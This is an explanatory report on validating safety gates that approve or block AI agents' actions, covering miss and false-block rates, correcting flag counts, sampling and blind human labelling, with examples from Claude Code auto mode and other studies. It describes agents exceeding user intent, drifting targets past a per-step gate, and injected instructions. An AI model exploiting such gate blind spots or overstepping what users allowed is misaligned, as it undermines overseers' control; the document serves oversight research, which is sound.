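# Validating a safety gate before relying on it as a control

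## What a safety gate is, and what it means to validate one

A safety gate is a check that allows or blocks an AI agent's proposed actions before they take effect. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as send email, move money, edit files or run commands. The model proposes each action and other software carries it out, with the gate between them. A check that only flags behaviour without blocking it is a monitor.

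Gates have begun to replace the person who used to click "approve". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that, from August 14, new sessions of the company's coding agent on several subscription plans would run behind a gate unless the user had chosen otherwise. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts they saw, which suggested to Anthropic that many of them clicked by habit. A gate also makes mistakes, and they are hard to notice because nothing in its log marks an allowed violation as an error. A violation is an action that the policy forbids, whatever the gate's verdict. Validating a gate means using cases with known right answers to find out whether its verdicts are good enough for a stated use in a stated scenario. The scenario consists of the agent, its tools, the policy and the kinds of action the gate will judge.

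### What goes in and what comes out

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) treats a gate as a function of the history of actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the scores of any judges that assess it. The gate can allow the action, block it, or substitute another, such as the same email without its attachment. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the policy and evidence of permission, such as a delegation that someone has since revoked, to the inputs. In its set-up, only an explicit "allow" leads to execution. A garbled answer stops the action just as a refusal does, so a count of blocks may include both.

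A gate can judge an action only from the information it receives, and designers differ on what to provide. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model that rules on actions receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the model to approve an action, and they remove tool results because hostile instructions enter through them. But without those results, the gate cannot tell whether a job name in a command came from a real query or the agent invented it. When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several such systems for coding agents, one of which uses only the user's request and the command.

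### An assistant that sends email and makes payments

The example used throughout is adapted from Ray. An assistant acts for a user through an email tool and a transfer tool. Its policy has two rules: never send personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list, and never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day.

Code can check the payment cap exactly. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of *v* when the total so far plus *v* is no greater than the cap *c*. With a cap of 500 and 420 already sent, it allows a transfer of 80 but blocks one of 81. The check needs little more than a clock that the agent cannot alter. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a cap of this form on every possible sequence of proposals without blocking a compliant one. The guarantee covers the rule as written. If one person holds two accounts, the code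 may keep two totals, and whoever wrote the rule has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Pattern-matching code can't reliably decide whether a text contains personal data. It can search for strings shaped like identity numbers, but that search would miss "the colleague by the window has surgery on the 14th", which identifies someone in a small office and discloses a medical fact without a name or identity number. A human or a model has to read the text to decide, and either will sometimes get it wrong.

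Looking up a recipient on the approved list is an exact check when the list is complete, but users sometimes approve recipients without listing them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and messaging. In 15 of the 16 test runs with a false alarm, the user had approved the recipient only in free text, which the system's allowlist did not use. One of the alarms was partly justified, because the agent had also sent money to the placeholder account UNKNOWN_IBAN.

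### Rules, trained classifiers and model judges

A hand-written rule is a logical formula over properties that code can test. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical one for agents that run code: block the action if it contains a destructive system instruction and does not target a temporary file. Each half of the rule is a predicate, a small function that returns true or false for a given event. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it fired. But hand-written rules are brittle, because strict ones block harmless work and loose ones let unforeseen violations through. Some violations also consist of steps that look innocent individually, such as reading a credential and then calling an outside service.

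A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples. It returns a category, usually with a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. It can catch wording that no rule author thought of, provided its training examples resemble the actions it will classify. *Parallax* (2026), a paper that tests its own gating system, shows the effect of a mismatch. Its classifier had been trained on prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. With the classifier active on every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fourteen of those blocks came from the classifier, which labelled ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as injections with a confidence of 1.00. When the system passed the affected action types to a language model instead, it blocked none of the 50.

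A model judge is a language model with the policy in its prompt. The policy can be changed by editing text, without retraining, and the judge can take context into account, which makes it the natural candidate for the personal-data rule. The core of Anthropic's auto mode, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a model judge by this definition. It is a version of Claude working from a fixed template with more than twenty default block rules. A judge can give different verdicts on the same request. Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the same 80 forbidden requests three times, changing only the random seed. It allowed 3 the first time, none the second and 14 the third.

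Gates often combine rules with a judge. In auto mode, rules immediately allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and the judge assesses most of the remaining actions. For the email assistant, code would check the cap and the recipient list, and a judge would read the message only if the recipient is not on the list. The judge's error rates then differ from the gate's, so testing the judge alone is no substitute for testing the whole gate. For example, if the judge wrongly finds personal data in an email to an approved recipient, the error does no harm because the personal data rule does not apply to approved recipients.

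### The two-by-two table

Setting verdicts against the truth gives four possible outcomes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested auto mode on 128 prompts about software operations. They wrote the prompts so that the user's aim was clear while the target, the possible damage or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, gives the counts:

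| | Gate blocks | Gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 27 (caught) | 115 (missed) |
| Permitted action | 22 (wrongly blocked) | 89 (rightly allowed) |

The miss rate, P(allow | violation), is the share of violations that the gate allows, here 115 of 142, or 81.0%. The false-block rate, P(block | permitted), is the share of permitted actions that the gate blocks, here 22 of 111, or 19.8%. The miss rate divides by the number of actual violations, and the false-block rate by the number of actions that were actually permitted. It is easy to mistakenly divide by the number of actions the gate blocked or allowed instead. For example, 22 of the gate's 49 blocks were wrong, or 45%, but that share would rise if violations became rarer, even if the gate stayed the same.

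Of the 253 actions, 160 reached the judge, and the miss rate among those was 70.3%. The percentages work out to 64 violations that the judge allowed and another 51 that never reached it because the allow rules had already let them through. The "truth" in the table also has a weakness, because another Claude model labelled the actions and people then checked its labels.

Anthropic's own figures for the same product are very different. The gate had a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% does not contradict the 81%, because the set of 52 is small and Ji and colleagues deliberately sought out ambiguity. The two miss rates cover different scenarios, and neither is a general miss rate for the gate.

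Lowering one of the two error rates also tends to raise the other. Auto mode's judge works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking, and the second reasons more slowly about whatever the first flagged. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic. Adding the slow stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Each pair of miss and false-block rates is an operating point. Ray shows that for a fixed stream of actions, and a fixed set of information about them, every miss rate has a lowest attainable false-block rate, and no combination of judges using the same information can go below it. More information can lower that minimum but doesn't always.

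### Instrument and control

A safety gate is a control when people use its verdicts to stop an agent's actions, and a measuring instrument when they count the verdicts to describe how the agent behaves.

Anthropic used its gate as a measuring instrument when it reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, had included a denial, and called this evidence that the gate was "doing real work". The count alone doesn't support that conclusion. If the false-block rate was still 0.4% and errors were independent, a session of 26 permitted actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Anthropic had firmer evidence about the gate as a control. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command and gave the gate the same commands. The testers refused 143 and the gate blocked 937, a miss rate of 11% for the gate. Every command in that test was dangerous, so it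 didn't measure false blocks, and subtler violations may well get through more often.

An untested gate can mislead in either direction, whether it is used to measure violations or to prevent them. Jing and colleagues used 160 test requests, half of them forbidden. Qwen3Guard, a harmful-content classifier they included as a comparison, blocked 8 requests, all of them forbidden. Counting its blocks as violations would give a violation rate of 5%, when the actual rate was 50%. As a control, it let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests.

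Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite problem when the researchers asked it for a structured report along with each decision. The gate let none of the 80 forbidden requests through, but the model actually denied only 22 of them. It broke the required format in 125 of its 160 answers, and each malformed answer blocked the request. The gate also blocked 70 of the 80 permitted requests, so counting every block as a violation would give a violation rate of 94%, when the true rate was 50%. When the researchers constrained the output to the required format, the number of permitted requests completed rose from 10 to 71, and the gate still let no forbidden requests through.

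A gate used to measure violations can miss many of them and still be useful, if the analyst knows the miss rate and can correct the count for it. If a gate with the same miss rate is used as a control, the violations it misses go ahead and cause harm. A gate that blocks every action stops all violations, but its decisions don't show how often violations occur. Enforcement also changes what the agent tries next, so error rates measured on recorded actions may not hold once the gate starts to block.

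### What "calibrated" means

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration means comparison with a reference. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* as a two-step operation. The first step relates the known values of measurement standards to what the instrument indicates for them, and the second uses that relation to turn later indications into results. Calibration doesn't change the instrument. A thermometer that reads two degrees high will still do so afterwards, but its owner now knows to subtract two. Changing the thermometer is called adjustment. In the vocabulary's entry for *adjustment of a measuring system*, JCGM warns against confusing the two and notes that an adjusted system usually needs calibrating again.

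The definition fits gates, except that it concerns quantities and a gate's verdict is a category. A draft revision, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), covers categorical properties more fully.

In statistics and machine learning, "calibrated" usually describes probabilities that match frequencies. If a classifier gives many actions a 0.8 probability of being violations, about 80% of them should be violations. The injection classifier in *Parallax* was badly calibrated by this standard, assigning full confidence to fourteen wrong labels. But even a perfectly calibrated classifier may not distinguish violations from other actions. If one action in a hundred is a violation, a classifier that assigns 0.01 to every action is perfectly calibrated, even though it scores violations the same as everything else.

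Ray uses calibration in another sense, to mean choosing a threshold that keeps the miss rate within a target. A threshold can meet the target even if the scores make no sense as probabilities, and sometimes the only threshold that meets it blocks every action. Ma and colleagues use the term more loosely when they describe rules that were "well-calibrated at deployment" and then drifted. They mean that the rules initially had a tolerable balance of errors.

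From here on, we use "calibration" in its metrological sense, which is measuring how a gate's verdicts relate to reference judgements in the scenario. Moving a threshold or rewriting a rule is adjustment, and the gate has to be calibrated again afterwards. Validation also requires deciding whether the measured rates are good enough for the intended use. A 5% miss rate might be acceptable for estimating how often the assistant tries to email personal data, but far too high for a gate that is the only thing preventing it.

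## Why few alarms can mean a permissive gate rather than a safe agent

Flags are actions that a gate blocks or a monitor reports, and their number depends on the checker as well as the agent. A low number may therefore mean that the agent kept to the policy, or that the gate is permissive, meaning that it has a high miss rate in the scenario at hand.

### The flag rate

Flags come from two places: violations that the gate catches and permitted actions that it wrongly blocks. Let *r* be the violation rate, the share of all proposed actions that break the policy. Let *d* be the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, and *b* the false-block rate. The flag rate *f* is then

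*f* = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose two assistants of the kind described earlier, with email and transfer tools, each propose 10,000 actions behind different gates.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 10 |
| Detection rate of its gate | 10% | 95% |
| False-block rate of its gate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Violations flagged | 20 | 9.5 |
| Permitted actions flagged | 9.8 | 99.9 |
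| Total flags | about 30 | about 109 |
| Violations that go ahead | 180 | 0.5 |

Agent A broke the policy twenty times as often as agent B but had less than a third as many flags. About 100 of agent B's 109 flags were false. If the operator moved agent A behind agent B's gate, agent A's flags would rise from 30 to about 288 with no change in its behaviour. A jump in flags after a gate upgrade therefore doesn't show that the agent has got worse.

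The flag rate alone can't distinguish these cases because it depends on both the violation rate and the detection rate, and neither is known. Even with the false-block rate fixed at 0.1%, the expected number of flags is about 30 for 21 violations with a 95% detection rate, 200 with a 10% rate, or 2,000 with a 1.1% rate.

### Correcting the count

If someone has measured *d* and *b*, only one unknown is left. Multiplying out the equation gives *f* = *b* + *r*(*d* − *b*), and so

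*r* = (*f* − *b*) / (*d* − *b*)

The numerator subtracts the flag rate that would occur even if every action were permitted. The denominator is the probability that a violation raises a flag minus the probability that a permitted action does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Papers usually write it using sensitivity (*d*) and specificity (1 − *b*).

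For agent A, 30 flags in 10,000 actions give an estimated violation rate of (0.003 − 0.001) / (0.1 − 0.001), or 2.0%, which matches the true rate. For agent B, the formula gives 0.1%, which is also correct, but this estimate is less reliable than it looks because the number of false flags would vary by about ten either way from one batch of 10,000 to the next, as many as the real violations in a batch.

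The correction estimates the total number of violations but doesn't identify which 180 of agent A's 9,970 allowed actions were violations, so it doesn't help a gate that serves as a control. It also requires *d* to be larger than *b*. When they are equal, as with a monitor that flags everything, including the actions of people doing the job properly, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about violations.

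### When the detection rate rests on a few tests

Suppose the 10% detection rate of agent A's gate came from a test in which the gate caught 2 of 20 known violations. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 1.2% to 31.7%. Using those two values in the formula, agent A's violation rate could be from about 0.6% to 18%, or roughly 60 to 1,760 violations. If the gate had instead caught 20 of 200 known violations, the range for agent A's violation rate would narrow to between 1.3% and 3.3%.

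That calculation treats the false-block rate as exact, but a small error in that rate would also change the result. If the rate were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, false blocks alone would account for all 30 flags, and the corrected violation rate would be zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that combines these uncertainties. With *N* logged actions, and a calibration test containing *n*₁ violations and *n*₀ permitted actions, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

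[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + *r*²*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *r*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*₀ ] / (*d* − *b*)²

The approximation is poor when the gate catches only two test violations, but it still shows where the uncertainty comes from. For agent A, with 20 test violations and 1,000 permitted test cases, the three terms in the numerator are 0.30 millionths for the log, 1.80 for the test violations and 0.96 for the permitted cases. The log contributes only a tenth of the total, so recording more traffic would hardly reduce the uncertainty, but testing more violations would help. Dividing by (*d* − *b*)² increases the total about a hundredfold, because *d* − *b* is only 0.099.

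Sometimes it is better to skip the correction. If reviewers labelled 200 of agent A's actions chosen at random, they would find four violations on average, which gives an interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%, much narrower than the range from the 20-case test. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the seven model judges they examined on it gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to assess the answers directly.

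### What happened when researchers corrected model judges

The correction removes bias when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 200 calibration cases per run. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With real votes from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals were also reliable but wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

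Correcting a measured rate for a judge's errors can produce an impossible estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had better data for its judge, which decided whether two review comments were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. When it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs in the main dataset, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. Such a zero means that false positives could explain all the matches, which is weaker than finding that no pairs were similar.

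The assumption most likely to fail is that *d* and *b* are the same in the calibration test as in use. The violation rate does not have to be the same, so the test can contain far more violations than normal traffic. But if the test violations are blatant and the real ones subtle, the measured *d* will be too high and the corrected violation rate too low. Anthropic and Ji and colleagues reported miss rates for auto mode ranging from 5.7% to 81%, so a correction that used the wrong one could be off by a factor of about five.

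A similar error can reverse a comparison between two agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used model judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with *d* − *b* at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

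Fiedler got the direction of the difference right with another method, PPI++, which starts from the accuracy of a labelled sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that estimate. It still put Gemma about 15 points ahead, and the interval excluded the true gap of 4.8 points. Comparing two agents behind the same gate therefore requires knowing the gate's error rates for each agent. If *d* − *b* is close to zero for either agent, changing the formula won't make up for the poor verdicts.

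### A gate that flags nothing

If the gate flags nothing, the correction has nothing to scale up. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automatic gate that passes or fails each conversation. The gate passed all 100 conversations, but a human reviewer found 23 distinct defects in them, such as a wrong cart or a mishandled order confirmation.

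The cause was mostly how the developers connected the parts. A model judge read every conversation, and in a set of 220 it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations and carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. Someone who tested only the judge would have concluded that the system detected many defects, even though the gate acted on none of them.

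Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of zero can't bound the true defect rate without independent data. For example, if tests had shown that a gate caught at least 20% of defects, zero flags in 100 conversations would put the defect rate below about 15%. Their gate's measured detection rate was zero, so the absence of flags was compatible with any defect rate. The evidence is from one product, and the count of 23 comes from a single analyst, but any defects the analyst missed would only make the gate's record worse.

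### What zero misses in *n* tests shows

A perfect test result is also weaker than it sounds. If a gate's true miss rate is *m*, it will catch *n* independent violations in a row with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest values of *n*. A gate that catches ten test cases out of ten could still have a miss rate as high as 26%. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 29 test cases without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

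*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this bound to criticise the rule that an agent may act unattended after ten clean approvals. It also points out that a low failure rate per action adds up over many actions. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Testers also have to set the number of tests in advance. If they restart the count after each failure, even a system that fails 10% of the time will eventually produce 29 successes in a row, after 202 attempts on average.

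When calculating a gate's miss rate, *n* is the number of violations in the test, not the number of actions. If reviewers checked all 10,000 of agent B's actions and found no misses, they would have seen the gate handle only ten violations, so the upper bound on the miss rate would be 26%, not 0.03%. Test violations that never reach the gate don't count toward *n* either.

The cases must also be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an evaluator for false alarms on 20 components and found none, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each operating regime gave 0 in 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper treats that as descriptive only. The 54 results come from only 20 components, so they can't all be independent.

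A bare "0% missed" is even harder to interpret, because it might mean none in 20 or, after rounding, two in 500. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined AI developers' published safety results, notes that a reported 0% without a denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that the count was zero.

Clean results are least informative about rare events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result should shift belief between two possible harm rates. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly evidence. Kaur, who works at a security-testing firm, argues that for rare harms a more discriminating test is more useful than a longer one. Suppose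 a permissive gate would miss a certain violation nine times in ten and a good gate would miss it one time in ten. A single catch favours the good gate by nine to one. Repeating a violation that both gates would catch equally often does not help testers tell them apart.

### When the gate defines the outcome

All these bounds hold only if violations are labeled independently of the gate. If the labels come from the gate's own verdict, or from the measurement behind it, the gate gets a perfect score no matter what it misses.

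*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a single-author preprint based on simulation, gives a clear example. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, the model proposed purity targets for both products. Before a proposal took effect, the gate copied the state of the simulated plant and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the new targets. It then checked the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the copy crossed any limit, the gate blocked the proposal and substituted the last one it had accepted.

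The main test crossed four operating points with five scenarios and ten random seeds, which made 200 gated runs of up to 12 proposals each. Over 1,839 proposals, the intercept rate, the share of unsafe proposals that the gate blocked, was 1.000. But the test counted a proposal as unsafe when the gate's logged margins showed that the copy had crossed a limit, which is exactly the condition on which the gate blocks. Only a software or logging fault could have lowered the score. Rosenthal calls the figure degenerate and the calculation "an audit of log consistency rather than an independent oracle". The gate blocked 590 proposals and missed none by this standard, so the 3/*n* rule would put its miss rate below about 0.5%, but that bound would be meaningless for the same reason.

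The gate let a dangerous pattern through. After a disturbance, the agent sometimes treated the column's drifting purity as its new specification and moved its targets to follow. Each early step was small, and the 30-minute simulation stayed inside all nine limits, so the gate allowed these proposals. The harm came from the sequence, but the gate checked each proposal separately. If the proposals had been labeled by where the sequence led, the early approvals would have counted as misses.

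The gate began to block only when the column was close to a limit. By then the last accepted target had drifted too, so substituting it for the blocked target kept the column off specification. The gate still helped at the worst operating point, where it cut the 95th percentile of accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. Adding one clarifying instruction to the agent's prompt worked better. Even without the gate, it cut the share of runs that drifted at that operating point from six in ten to none.

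### Block rates and agreement with the current policy

The distillation study also shows that a block rate can rank behaviour badly. At the operating point where six of ten ungated runs drifted, the gate blocked 23 of 120 proposals in the same scenario. At another point, where none of the ten ungated runs drifted, it blocked the first proposal in all 50 gated runs and ended them. The specified purity of 0.99 was exactly the safety limit, and the column's ordinary controller overshot it very slightly. This overlap between target and limit caused 534 of the 590 blocks. In 221 cases the gate replaced the specification with the same specification, while 318 blocks replaced a proposal that really was off target.

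A gate's block and allow rates can't be read as its false-block and miss rates, because each mixes right and wrong verdicts in proportions that depend on what the agent proposed. Even a flag rate close to the true violation rate may hide many errors, because misses and false alarms offset each other. The catalogue judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, but its overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

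Judging a new gate by its agreement with the policy already in force gives it a higher score for repeating the old gate's mistakes. Agent A's gate blocks 20 of 200 violations and 10 permitted actions. If a replacement caught the same 20 violations and another 170, with no false blocks, the two gates would disagree on 180 actions, so their agreement would be 98.2%. A gate that allowed everything would disagree with the old one on only 30 actions and score 99.7%. If the operator treated the old verdicts as correct, the better gate would appear to miss a third of violations, when it really misses 5%.

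*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate in use at Uber. The paper uses block rates and disagreements between policies to find cases worth investigating, and takes error rates only from cases with independent labels. Those labeled cases need to include some on which the gates agree. In the example, the 9,800 actions that both gates allow include ten violations. Reviewers would have to label a random sample of about 2,500 of those actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

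## Checking the gate against human judgements

Labels that don't depend on the gate usually come from people. Reviewers read a sample of the agent's proposed actions, use the policy to decide which are violations, and only then compare their answers with the gate's decisions. The comparison gives a miss rate and a false-block rate, each with an uncertainty interval. These estimates can be badly wrong if the reviewers see only blocked actions, know what the gate decided, or work from a guide that repeats the gate's rules.

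### The labelling guide

A labelling guide turns the policy into questions that two careful reviewers would answer the same way. For the email assistant, it would have to specify whether a work phone number is personal data, and whether a recipient counts as approved if the user named them in a chat message but never added them to the list. Reviewers also need a "can't tell" answer. If they use it often, the policy is unclear, and the policy's owner has to clarify it before anyone can measure the gate. A trial run on a few dozen actions, which the reviewers discuss and then discard, reveals many of these problems early.

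The guide has to follow the policy even where the gate's rules are narrower. Otherwise the reviewers only check that the gate does what its designers programmed. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audited detectors whose rules were narrower than the behaviour they were meant to detect. The researchers gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result on about 15% of calls. One detector recorded a "verification" whenever an agent sent the calculator the same expression again. But agents often corrected an error without a second call, for instance by carrying on with the right value, 30, after the calculator returned 29. By the researchers' automatic count, Claude Opus 4.8 silently replaced the wrong value in 260 of 460 classifiable cases, and Mistral Large 3 in 201 of 237.

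In those cases the detector recorded no verification. That was correct by its definition, but it would have misled anyone who used the output to measure whether agents notice bad results. The detector also counted agents stuck in a loop as verifying, because they repeated calls. Similarly, a gate that searches emails for identity numbers can work exactly as coded and still let out personal data in other forms. Reviewers will miss this if their guide defines personal data as an identity number.

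### Sampling allowed actions

Reviewers need to label allowed actions as well as blocked ones, because every miss is among the allowed actions. They may be inclined to review only the blocked actions, since there are few of them and users complain about wrongful blocks. In the earlier example, agent A's gate blocked 30 actions and allowed 9,970, including 180 violations. Labelling all 30 blocked actions would show that 20 blocks were right and 10 were wrong, but it would not reveal any of the 180 violations.

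A small random sample of allowed actions isn't much better. A sample of 100 contains 1.8 violations on average, and the chance that it contains none is about (1 − 180/9,970)^100, or 16%. A reviewer whose sample contained none might report that the gate had missed nothing, when it had missed nine violations in ten. A random sample of 300 would almost always include some violations, but the resulting estimate of the number missed (actually 180) would still have a standard error of about 76.

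Reviewers can get more from 300 labels by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. They divide the allowed actions into strata using features that software can compute, such as whether an email goes to someone not on the approved list. Suppose 1,000 of agent A's allowed actions fall into a risky stratum with 170 violations, and the other 8,970 include 10. If the reviewers label 150 actions from each stratum, they should find about 26 violations in the risky sample and probably none in the other.

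They then have to weight the results. Each labelled action from the risky stratum stands for 1,000/150, or 6.7 actions, and each of the others stands for 59.8. The 26 violations therefore represent about 173. Without the weights, they would extrapolate from 26 in 300 to 864 violations among the allowed actions, nearly five times the weighted estimate. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 37, half that of the simple random sample.

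The low-risk stratum still needs labels, because even if all 150 of its labelled actions are clean, its violation rate could be as high as 2%, which would add 177 violations. The outer ends of the intervals for both strata put the number of violations the gate missed between 120 and 420. It caught 20, so its miss rate is between 86% and 95%. The count is uncertain, but the miss rate is precise enough to show clearly that the gate is permissive. The false-block rate is 10 in about 9,800 permitted actions, or 0.1%.

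Adeniji and colleagues used this design to check another of their detectors, which flags silent replacements of a wrong value. They sampled 30 of the 1,020 events it had flagged and 30 of the 2,148 it had not. One annotator confirmed 20 of the 23 flagged events that allowed a clear answer, and found 10 more silent replacements among 24 unflagged ones. After weighting by group size, the detector finds an estimated 50% of silent replacements. Without weighting, the estimate would be two thirds (20 of the 30 the annotator found), which is too high because the unflagged group was about twice as large as the flagged one.

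The wording of the definition mattered even more. It excluded events in which the agent had repeated the same calculation, but eight of the ten extra events the annotator found were of that kind. If those eight don't count as misses, the estimate rises from 50% to 83%.

### Hiding the verdict

Reviewers who can see the gate's verdict may simply accept it. In the first round of Adeniji and colleagues' audit, one author reviewed 90 agent runs with the automatic labels on screen, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in a single step. The detector for whether an agent had recovered from an error matched this reviewer in 19 of 19 cases, but this is weak evidence because the reviewer could see the detector's labels. In a second round, two annotators who did not see the labels agreed with the detector in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 cases. The two rounds aren't directly comparable, because the second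 used a random sample and the researchers had revised the detector to fit runs from the first.

To hide the gate's verdict from reviewers, the record should omit the verdict column and stop at the proposed action. A longer record would show them the denial message or the agent trying another route. Blocked and allowed actions should also appear in random order. Reviewers should, however, see evidence that was unavailable to the gate. For instance, people labelling actions for a test of auto mode would need the tool results that its judge never receives.

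Labels taken from a log of users' past approvals can be poor, even though they are easy to collect and the users never saw the gate's verdict. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The gate blocked 800 of those 910 and allowed 6 of the 143 that testers refused. Treating the testers' clicks as the truth would have put the gate's miss rate at 4% (6 of 143), when it was really 11% (116 of 1,053). It would also have put the false-block rate at 88% (800 of 910), although the gate made no false blocks, since all the commands were dangerous.

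The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who label actions for a validation have more time and a different task, but long runs of harmless cases may dull their attention too. Short sessions and a sample with plenty of risky actions should help.

### Settling disagreements

Two people should label each action independently, for at least part of the sample, because a single reviewer's mistakes can go unnoticed. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough version of this for a benchmark of safety decisions about requests and answers, many of them with images. Two annotators from a pool of five labelled each case as "allow", "warn", "review" or "refuse", without seeing each other's answers or any model's. A language model assessed each case separately.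 Where the two people disagreed, or agreed with each other but not with the model, a sixth person and a second model each proposed a resolution. The three annotators who hadn't labelled the case then voted between the proposals without knowing who had written which.

The two annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Of the 4,032 disagreements, only 82 were between "allow" and "refuse". The most common disagreement, with 1,468 cases, was over whether to allow something outright or with a warning. A gate that can only allow or block needs fewer distinctions than the annotators made, and grouping "allow" with "warn" and "review" with "refuse" raises their agreement to about 92%.

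In this procedure, the model was mainly used to reopen 932 cases on which both people had agreed. This is an efficient way to find shared oversights, but it would be a mistake to use the gate under test for it. If reviewers reconsider only the labels that contradict the gate, the corrections can only move the labels towards its verdicts, and both measured error rates will fall. Reviewers also need to reread a random sample of the labels that agree with the gate.

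### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare the gate with the reviewers' labels is to calculate the percentage of actions on which they agree, but this figure is nearly useless when violations are rare. If reviewers label 2% of actions as violations, a gate that allows everything agrees with them 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement could have arisen by chance:

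κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the gate kept its overall block rate but blocked actions at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A gate that allows everything has observed and expected agreement of 0.98, so its kappa is 0. The table compares three gates on the same 10,000 actions, of which 200 are violations.

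| Gate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 98.0% | 0 |
| Agent A's gate, which misses 90% of violations | 98.1% | 0.17 |
| A gate that misses 5% and wrongly blocks 1% | 98.9% | 0.77 |

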